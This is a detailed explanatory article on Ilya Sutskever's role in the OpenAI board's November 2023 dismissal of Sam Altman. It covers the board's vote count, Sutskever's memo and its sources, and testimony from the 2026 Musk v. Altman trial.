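# Ilya Sutskever's role in the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, November 2023

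## OpenAI's board in 2023 and why Altman's removal became possible

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within a week. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had taken complaints about Altman to three other directors, set them out in a memo and voted for the removal. Three days after the dismissal, he said publicly that he regretted his part, and he signed the staff's letter demanding Altman's return. In court in May 2026, he said he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026).

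The board had six members, so a majority was four. Three members did not work at OpenAI. The other three were Altman, his close ally Greg Brockman, and Sutskever, so the fourth vote had to come from Sutskever. Four votes would not have been enough a year earlier, when the board was larger.

### What the board could do

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Elon Musk helped launch it, and that its one mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people, benefits all humanity. The charity later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars in it, but the charity's directors kept control. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* explains that the directors did not have to give large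 investors any say in running the company, because they were guided by the mission rather than profit.

This reverses the usual position of a company board, whose directors answer to shareholders. OpenAI's parent had no shares. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that analysed the affair, pointed to OpenAI documents under which the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit for investors and employees. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, goes further and states that the "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce one owed to humanity at large. The directors also had the ordinary duties of people who run a nonprofit. An agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured two years later describes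 these duties. It states that the nonprofit's directors must act with loyalty and care, and it lists the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, but not investors, as those to whom they owe duties.

Investors had another kind of leverage. Microsoft could withhold the computing power that ran OpenAI's products, as Fortune (2023) noted. This let Microsoft punish a board decision but gave it no vote on it beforehand.

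The rules for removing a director are in the charity's bylaws, adopted in January 2016 and attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's charity regulator. The directors are also the corporation's "members", a role somewhat like that of shareholders, and only the members can elect or remove a director. They can remove one without cause. They can also do it without a meeting, a formal vote or prior notice by signing a written consent, which they can do electronically. The consent needs as many signatures as the votes required to carry the motion at a meeting with every member present. A bare majority of directors could therefore remove a colleague without telling them beforehand.

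The bylaws treat dismissing a chief executive differently from removing a director. The board can dismiss any officer with or without cause, but it must hold a meeting to do so unless every director consents in writing. Each director must get at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting by telephone or electronic message. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority could therefore surprise a chief executive who also sat on the board. It could first remove the likely objectors as directors by written consent, and the remaining directors could then dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent.

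The filed bylaws cap the board at seven directors, but OpenAI later had nine, so the members had probably amended the bylaws before 2023, and other clauses may have changed too. The certificate of incorporation in the same filing provides for no members, which is hard to reconcile with bylaws that make the directors members. Under either document, nobody outside the board had a vote.

### The six directors

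Nguyen's article in Harvard's law and technology journal lists the directors at the time of the removal. Most of the dates below come from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, an essay published the day after the dismissal, in which Loeber reconstructed the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages.

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive, had been a director since the founding.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder and president, chaired the board.
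- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, had been a director since 2017 at the latest.
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former chief technology officer of Facebook, joined in April 2018.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in 2018. She had run GeoSim Systems, a maker of city-modelling software, and held a post at the Rand Corporation, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*.
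- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined in September 2021. She had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors in that they did not work at OpenAI, but Loeber doubted that they were independent in any stronger sense. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chat platform that partly used OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. McCauley and Toner both sat on the advisory board of the same AI governance institute, which in Loeber's view made their votes too predictable. These are fair points about the board's composition, but as Loeber acknowledged, they are not evidence of why anyone voted as they did.

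Of the four directors who turned against Altman, only Sutskever saw the company from the inside every day. He had helped found OpenAI and led its science, and from July 2023 he also co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He was not close to the other three directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the record of his sworn questioning on October 1, 2025, he said that before he raised Altman's management with Toner, he had dealt with her "not too frequently" in 2023, and with McCauley "also not frequently". He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings.

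Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not on the board, but she supplied Sutskever with much of his material and became interim chief executive when the board removed Altman. Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* recounted that she then joined the calls for the board to resign, and that the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered Altman and Brockman jobs during the crisis. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued over the company's turn to profit. Sutskever had to give evidence under oath in that case, Musk v. Altman.

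### Counting the votes

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members: the six above, plus Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd. The last three left within about half a year.

Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, and nobody took their seats. Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, announced his departure in early March, though his LinkedIn profile dates it to January. According to Malay Mail (2023), he said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest because his venture capital firm was backing companies that paid to use OpenAI's tools. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Altman had asked him to go and was adamant about it. Zilis, a venture capitalist with close ties to Musk, resigned on March 23; Loeber found no stated reason. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, resigned on July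 13 to concentrate on a presidential campaign, which he abandoned in October.

The table shows how each departure affected the number of votes needed for a removal. "The later four" are Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

| Board | Directors | Majority | Could the later four remove Altman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 5 | No, one vote short |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | No, one vote short |
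| After Zilis left (March 23) | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| After Hurd left (July 13) | 6 | 4 | Yes |

The number of votes needed to remove Altman fell to four in March, when Zilis left. Hurd's departure in July did not lower it further and, if anything, made removal harder, because Altman's four opponents could no longer lose one of their own votes and replace it with Hurd's. Had any one of the three departed directors stayed, the board would have had seven members, and four votes would still have been a majority. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely in that case, but the vote count does not support this. A seventh director might have talked the others out of it or warned Altman, but blocking the removal by vote would have taken two of the three.

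If Altman did push Hoffman out, as Semafor's sources said, then he helped to bring the threshold within his opponents' reach.

Without Sutskever, the independent directors had three votes out of six, which is a tie. Under the 2016 bylaws, a vote at a meeting, unlike a written consent, needs only a majority of the directors present, and four directors make a quorum. The three could therefore have won by three votes to two if Sutskever had stayed away while Altman and Brockman attended. But they would have had to give everyone two days' notice, and Altman and Brockman could have blocked the vote by not attending, since three directors are not a quorum. For a removal that depended on surprise, the three needed Sutskever's agreement. He needed theirs just as much, since a refusal from D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner would also have prevented the removal. Unlike them, Sutskever was a founder and an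 executive, so his was the vote Altman had most reason to count on after Brockman's.

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic, a rival led by the former OpenAI executives Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever testified that he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and "at least at one point" expressed support for it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in a comment that Willison (2023) republished that November, argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and make the majority permanent. Gwern thought the other directors could foresee this, and that it explained why they had never agreed on replacements for the empty seats.

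The argument works only if Sutskever sided with Altman. On a board of five, three votes are a majority. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have made three, but so would Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley, so Sutskever would have had the deciding vote. He had long wanted Altman gone, so it is odd that he backed, even briefly, the removal of a director whose vote he would need. Nothing in his testimony explains this. He may really have objected to the article and not thought about the votes, or he may not yet have decided to act.

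### How long Sutskever had considered it

Sutskever's account of the timing fits the count fairly well. Near the end of the deposition, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read him a sentence from a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that he had been waiting for board dynamics that would allow Altman's replacement. He agreed that this was correct. Asked which dynamics, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said the moment came with "a sequence of rapid departures from the board for different reasons", though he could not remember who had left or why.

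Eddy then asked Sutskever how long he had been planning to propose the removal. He said "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible before. When she asked how long he had been considering it, he replied, "At least a year."

That puts his first thoughts of removing Altman in November 2022 or earlier, when the board still had nine members and the four directors who later removed him would have been one vote short. So his distinction between considering and planning the removal reflects a practical difference. If a board of nine lacked a majority that was "not obviously friendly" to Altman, he must have counted at least five people as friendly. Two were Altman and Brockman, and unless he had doubts about some of the independent directors, the other three were Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd. This is an inference, since he named nobody.

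Four directors could have removed Altman from late March onward, but they did not act until November, so the vote count only partly explains the timing. Directors who were "not obviously friendly" with Altman were not necessarily willing to dismiss him. Sutskever needed three of his fellow directors and seldom spoke to two of them, so he would have had to find out where they stood.

Press coverage of the 2026 trial has blurred this chronology. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports in both its headline and its opening that he spent a year collecting evidence. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ used nearly identical wording, which looks more like shared copy than independent reporting. According to later paragraphs of the Reuters article, however, Sutskever confirmed only that he had been thinking about acting against Altman for at least a year, and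 said he prepared his document at the board's request. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported from the same testimony that he had spent about a year "thinking about concerns" with Altman's leadership.

The deposition supports the Bloomberg version. In it, Sutskever said he spoke to the three independent directors first. Only after some of those discussions did D'Angelo, or all three together, ask him to collect supporting screenshots, and most or all of the ones he used came from Murati. He may well have been keeping track of incidents before that, since he testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". But his sworn account is that he had wanted Altman out for a year or more, and was asked for evidence after he found directors who would listen.

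## What Sutskever told the other directors, and the evidence he gave them

Sutskever took his complaints about Altman's management to Helen Toner, though the two had seldom dealt with each other that year. Toner testified that the removal began with this conversation (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She said the directors saw "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), and did not claim that any one act decided the matter.

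The directors already had worries about Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that what they heard from Sutskever and Murati had materially advanced these worries. One earlier worry concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the internal body that reviewed new OpenAI models before release. Altman had claimed that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one, Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux* (Mowshowitz, 2025) summarises Hagey's article point by point. Mowshowitz was not a neutral reader, because he had argued since the crisis that Altman deserved to lose the job.

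Sutskever went on to talk to all three independent directors. Before he sent them anything in writing, he told them that Altman lied to and undermined executives, and they expressed concern. He thought it was "most likely" D'Angelo who then asked him for screenshots.

Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked Sutskever at the deposition whether he had wanted the directors to act on what he wrote. Sutskever replied that he wanted them to become aware of it, but that he thought action was appropriate. When Molo asked what action, Sutskever said "termination."

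### Toner's article and McCauley's alleged remark

That same autumn, Sutskever supported removing Toner over her October article. It is unclear whether this was before or after he first confided in her. Two years later he could no longer recall what the article had criticised about OpenAI.

Hagey's article contains a possible explanation for Sutskever's support. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave because of her article, but McCauley had not said this. If so, Altman gave Sutskever the false impression that even one of the independent directors wanted Toner gone. The lie would also have been easy to uncover once Sutskever and McCauley began discussing Altman.

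The story fits the sequence of events well, but Sutskever's testimony neither confirms nor contradicts it. He remembered discussing Toner's position with Altman, but not the specifics. The alleged remark also cannot be the whole reason for his support, because he still disapproved of the article when he testified in 2025.

Mowshowitz thought this lie alone required Altman's dismissal. It differs in kind from most of the known charges in Sutskever's memo, which concern what Altman told executives. Here, Altman allegedly misled one director about another to change the membership of the board that supervised him.

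### Two disappearing memos

Sutskever sent the 52-page Altman memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. When Molo asked why the full board did not get it, Sutskever said he was having the discussions only with those three. He said he did not tell Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

He used a form of disappearing email because he worried that "those memos" would leak, a worry he could describe only as "a generalized concern". The plural suggests that he sent his second memo, which criticised OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the same way. He confirmed that he wrote it and sent it to the board, but much less is known about it. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy but Musk's did not, and the deposition ended with the two sides arguing over whether Musk's team had ever asked for it.

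Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown Murati the final version of the Altman memo. Nobody else at OpenAI saw it before the directors did. The secrecy is understandable if he was right about how Altman would react, but it kept him from checking the charges with anyone who might have warned Altman, and it gave Altman no chance to answer them.

### The charges against Altman

On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives and setting them against one another. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he alleged that this led to a loss of trust and productivity. The lawyers at the deposition went through only some of the episodes in the rest of the memo, so the public knows only part of it.

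The best-known episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI was preparing in 2023. Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, had allegedly said something different. Sutskever's heading for this part was "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The charge concerns what Altman said about a lawyer's advice, and does not depend on whether the model was dangerous or needed a review.

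A second episode involved Sutskever himself and Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who had once worked for him and had risen to lead major research at OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied, undermined both him and Murati, and pitted Pachocki against him. When Eddy, for OpenAI, asked what the lie was, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Eddy asked whether he perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's own lawyer objected and he never replied. Hagey gives a more specific account, in which Altman promised each man that he could direct the company's research, and the confusion led to months of lost productivity. Altman could not have kept both promises, so one of them may have been a lie, or he may have told each man what he wanted to hear and put off the decision.

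One of the older examples concerns Dario Amodei, who, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever said he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright. He placed the episode under "Pitting People Against Each Other", together with a claim that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Murati.

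Under another heading, "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", Sutskever described meetings between Altman and Murati that Diane Yoon also attended. This looks like an episode described in Hagey's article. There, Murati complained about Altman's management, and he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. The memo included a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman. Field described a list of complaints, dated September 30, 2022, that may be the same review or a related one. Murati apparently gave it to Altman directly. In it she wrote that "constant panic" over projects, people and goals was causing "chaos and churn", and she asked Altman to bring concerns to her rather than let her hear them from others.

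Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups and that Altman had previously run, had pushed Altman out "for similar behaviors", such as creating chaos and starting too many projects. He added that, as he understood it, the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman as well.

### One main source

Eddy spent much of her time asking how Sutskever knew these things. Murati had given him screenshots, including text messages between Altman and Brockman, and several claims that Sutskever did not check with the people involved.

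| Claim in the Altman memo | Sutskever's source | Person he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | Jason Kwon |
| Altman retaliated against Murati | Murati, including her own review of Altman | Diane Yoon |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Murati, relating a conversation with the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap | Brad Lightcap |
| Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Greg Brockman |

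Sutskever said it "didn't occur" to him to speak to them, and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. When Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position, but had since realised that his knowledge was second-hand.

This is a serious weakness in a document meant to justify dismissing a chief executive, but it affects some items more than others. A screenshot records what somebody wrote, whoever passes it on, and the main danger is that the person who chose it may have left out messages that would change its meaning. The Y Combinator claim is much weaker evidence, because Lightcap told Murati, who told Sutskever, who told the directors. Sutskever himself witnessed Altman's side of one conversation in the Pachocki episode.

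Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. As far as he knew, nobody on the board spoke to Welinder. He did not know whether anyone had spoken to McGrew or Ryder, and he had not discussed doing so with the directors.

The directors did, however, speak to Murati themselves, and Toner testified that those conversations had been a significant factor in the decision, Field reported. They were therefore not relying solely on Sutskever's account of what Murati thought, though they were hearing more directly from the same source rather than adding a second one.

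Sutskever later conceded that he should have known more before relying on the charges, but he did not concede that any of them was false. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

### Murati's testimony and Altman's answers

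The jury saw Murati's sworn video deposition on May 6, 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that she said Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, Murati said "No." She had checked with Kwon and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the DSB. Peters did not name the model, but the details match the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

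This answers the question that Sutskever could not. If Murati's memory is right, the review took place, and the alleged lie did not lead to the public release of an unreviewed model. It could have, but Murati prevented that by asking Kwon, which Sutskever later did not do.

Murati's testimony makes the charge considerably stronger, since she gave it under oath and had direct knowledge of both conversations. But it is not independent corroboration, because she made the charge originally. Kwon, the company's top lawyer, could provide that. Hagey reported that he said he had not given the advice Altman attributed to him, which would help a good deal if it came from Kwon directly and not from Murati's record of their exchange. Toner's discovery about the GPT-4 enhancements is a separate reported case of Altman misstating what the DSB process had settled, and one that a director found herself.

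Murati's testimony on the broader charges nearly repeated the memo's first page. When asked whether by autumn 2023 she found Altman candid and honest with her, she answered "Not always", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She answered yes when lawyers asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another. She was concerned that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

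Although Murati supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the removal. This does not fit easily with Sutskever's testimony that he and she had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Perhaps she discussed it without favouring it, or favoured it until she saw the consequences.

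Altman took the stand on May 12 and denied being dishonest. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that, under questioning by Molo, Altman said he was sure he had been untruthful at some time in his life, but denied lying to advance his business interests. He said he did not think he had misled people he did business with. When Molo said that such people had repeatedly called him a liar, Altman replied, "I've heard people say that."

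In these answers, Altman denies intending to deceive, and "misunderstandings" could in principle cover both the exchange about legal advice and the promises to Pachocki and Sutskever. But his answers are general, and he doesn't give his own account of what he told Murati about Kwon or what he told Sutskever about McCauley. A jury could reasonably believe that Altman meant no harm and still accept most of what Murati described. But nothing in Murati's reported testimony supports the claims about Y Combinator and Stripe, so they should carry little weight.

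### What moved Sutskever

The memo is the best evidence of Sutskever's motives, because he wrote it before the removal and expected few people to read it. Its known contents are about honesty and management. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", and Mowshowitz concluded from Hagey's reporting that the removal was not about AI safety.

In May 2026, Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and Reuters reported that this included the creation of safe AGI. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which he objects to an environment where "executives don't have the correct information". On this reasoning, Altman's conduct threatened safety indirectly, because people who cannot trust what their chief executive tells them will struggle to do anything difficult,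 including building AGI safely. The same argument would apply to a company designing aircraft. Neither it nor the GPT-4 Turbo charge requires Altman to have been reckless about AI. Still, Sutskever co-led the Superalignment team, and he may have cared more about the effect on safety than the memo's language suggests.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave the least flattering explanation in an email to Satya Nadella and other colleagues on November 19, 2023, two days after the dismissal. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) includes the opening of the email among other documents from Musk v. Altman. Scott wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman over computing power and over Pachocki. OpenAI's researchers wanted more of the specialised chips (GPUs) that train models, and resented how many went to ChatGPT and other products.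 Pachocki's breakthroughs had led Altman to promote him and put him in charge of the main model research. Scott thought that Sutskever had had "a very, very hard time" watching a former subordinate become the leader and solve a problem on which Sutskever had made little or no progress for years.

Scott's email deserves less weight than it gets in *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article that reproduces it in full and presents it as the clearest account yet of the dismissal. Scott was giving Microsoft's "best understanding" during a crisis in which Microsoft was on Altman's side, and he had first heard of the removal some 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. He did not mention the memo or any complaint about honesty. He also defended Altman's decisions on both disputes as correct, so the email is partly an argument for Altman. The quarrel over resources was probably real, since Murati's 2022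 list also mentions disagreement among executives about the importance of the team that built products. But none of the charges that the lawyers discussed at the deposition mentioned GPUs.

The rivalry with Pachocki is harder to dismiss. Hagey also linked it to the removal, and in Mowshowitz's summary, Sutskever began looking to replace Altman when Altman made his conflicting promises. But by Sutskever's own testimony, he had first thought of removing Altman by November 2022. Scott did not say when the promotion happened. If it was in 2023, it could not have prompted those first thoughts, though it could have made Sutskever more willing to act.

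The same events could have both wounded Sutskever's pride and led him to complain of dishonesty. He made the Pachocki episode one of his charges and listed himself among the people Altman had undermined. He could still have reported accurately what he was told despite this grievance, but on this charge he had both the most direct knowledge and the most personal reason to judge Altman harshly.

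## The vote of November 17 and the reason the board gave

Field reports that on November 16, 2023, a day before the public heard of Altman's removal, directors Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended his employment and named Murati interim chief executive. The 2016 bylaws allowed them to do this without a meeting only if no other directors remained, so they had presumably removed Altman and Brockman from the board first, or did so in the same papers.

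At about noon in California on Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Grand Prix. Sutskever told him the board was removing him, according to Mollman (2023). Within half an hour Sutskever had set up another video call and told Brockman, who had founded the company with the two of them.

The board wanted Brockman to stay on as president, but not as chairman or a board member. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that he resigned within hours, writing to staff, "Based on today's news, I quit." Jakub Pachocki, the researcher Altman had allegedly set against Sutskever, resigned the same day in support of Altman.

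Microsoft had almost no warning and no time to intervene. Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024) put the warning at a minute. Kevin Scott's email, written two days after the events, implies a longer one, since he said he had heard 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Scott was describing his own experience, so his figure is probably right for him, and Axios may have meant the formal notice.

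That afternoon Sutskever defended the decision to the whole staff. He denied that it was a hostile takeover and, according to the *New York Times*, said it had been necessary to protect OpenAI's mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever's memo had been about lying and bad management, so his appeal to the mission gave staff little idea of what had persuaded him.

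### The wording of the announcement

OpenAI (2023) explained the removal publicly in a short post, which later became exhibit DX 1040 in Musk v. Altman. The directors' main charge was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities. They added that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company.

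"Not consistently candid" can mean lying or leaving things out, and "consistently" allows that Altman was candid some of the time. The directors said this hindered their own work. They could not supervise the company if they could not rely on what its chief executive told them. They did not accuse him of breaking the law or of releasing anything dangerous.

The board gave no example and mentioned safety only as one of the functions Murati already led. But it cited OpenAI's mission and the structure built to serve it just before calling new leadership "necessary". A reader could easily conclude that Altman had endangered the mission in some way the board would not name.

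The post gives even less detail about Brockman. It says he will be "stepping down as chairman" and will keep his job, but it shows that he had also left the board only by omitting him from the list of remaining directors. The directors gave no reason, although Sutskever had sent them a separate memo criticising Brockman.

The post also attributes the decision to "a deliberative review process". O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press the next morning, wrote that OpenAI had pushed Altman out after "a review found" that he was not candid, which sounds like a formal investigation. The directors had deliberated for at least several weeks, but they had not conducted a formal investigation. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever, who had been a director at least as long as any of the other three, calls the process "rushed" and blames the board's inexperience "in board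 matters".

Most of the known charges in the Altman memo concern how Altman treated his executives and what he told them, while the board's announcement accused him of failing to be candid with the board. The charges about Murati and Pachocki, even if true, would not show that Altman had told the directors anything untrue. Evidence of that had to come mainly from the independent directors' own dealings with him.

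The board explained its decision again on Sunday, November 19, in a statement quoted by Field. It said Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined its supervision of the company. This repeated the earlier charge in different words, again without an example. Murati, by then two days into the job, texted Nadella at Microsoft that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the statement.

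Murati's reluctance mattered because she was both the board's new chief executive and the main source of its evidence. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done much of this herself by telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor, but said she "seemed totally uninterested" in doing so. Her reluctance may help explain the board's silence, since the directors could hardly describe executives' complaints without exposing who had made them, but it does not explain why they also kept quiet about their own experiences with Altman.

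### The examples that came later

Toner gave her first detailed account in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

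Toner's "we" must mean the directors who did not work at OpenAI, since Sutskever, its chief scientist, can hardly have learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied to Toner in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Few at the company expected much of it. According to *The Atlantic*, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Altman may not have thought the launch worth reporting, so the episode is a poor example of dishonesty, though a better one of how little the outside directors heard.

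Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman legally owned, is more serious. She said he had not told the board that he owned it, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI answered that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, that it always meant this to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. Even if he stood to gain nothing, the board needed to know about the ownership to judge his independence for itself.

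Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked. She gave no examples on the podcast, but her description fits a reported episode in which Altman allegedly overstated the safety approvals for GPT-4 enhancements. Of the known examples, this one most closely matches the board's announcement, because it involves a false statement to directors about something they were supposed to oversee.

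Toner's last example was Altman's attempt to push her off the board over her October 2023 article. Hetzner's account says the conflict came to a head over the article, but Toner thought the press had overplayed its importance. She said Altman began lying to other directors about her in late October, when they were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing him. On this chronology, his attempt confirmed suspicions the directors already had.

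Toner also explained why the directors had not acted earlier. Whenever one of them raised a problem, Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation". This suggests how a memo about executives could have influenced a decision about candour towards the board. Directors who had accepted Altman's explanations one at a time probably found them harder to believe after two of the company's most senior people said he misled them too. This inference fits Toner's 2026 testimony that she and her colleagues had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause".

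McCauley gave similar testimony in a video shown to the jury on May 7, 2026. She said the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. The directors heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported the phrase quoted in its headline.

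She explained more clearly why candour mattered so much at OpenAI. She had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. By 2023 she expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher. Without reliable information, the board would not know when to use its legal power to stop the company.

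Shivon Zilis, who left the board in March 2023 and took no part in the removal, testified that several incidents while she was a director had made her worry about Altman's candour too, ABC7 News reported. She considered Altman a friend, but she also has four children with Musk, who was suing Altman, so she was not a neutral witness.

D'Angelo does not appear to have explained his vote publicly. He was the only one of the four to stay on the board after Altman's return, and he was still a member in March 2024 when the board unanimously backed Altman's leadership. He may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty, or concluded that OpenAI was better off with Altman anyway.

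Toner included Sutskever when she said that "all four of us who fired him" had stopped believing what Altman told them. Sutskever's own testimony supports that general conclusion. According to Reuters, he again confirmed the charges of lying and of "undermining and pitting executives against one another" in court in May 2026. But he has not publicly endorsed Toner's examples about ChatGPT or the startup fund. His evidence about GPT-4 Turbo concerned a lie to Murati, not to the directors, and at his deposition he did not describe any lie in the campaign against Toner. His sworn evidence therefore adds little to the board's specific public accusation.

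### Rival explanations

Because the board gave no details, some people suspected a financial or criminal scandal. OpenAI's management ruled out "malfeasance" in an internal memo that Axios obtained, and nothing that has emerged since points to such a scandal.

Many more people suspected a dispute over AI safety. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive on November 19, denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Shear had not taken part in the decision and was relying on what the directors told him, but they had little reason to mislead the man they had just hired. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December that the dismissal "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

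This seems slightly at odds with her complaint about safety processes. The two are compatible if the directors objected that Altman gave them false information about OpenAI's precautions, and had no dispute with him over how cautious it should be. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour to testify as an expert on nonprofits, drew a similar distinction. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony that she made sure the model went through review contradicts the first part of that assumption, but does not undermine his point about the false statement.

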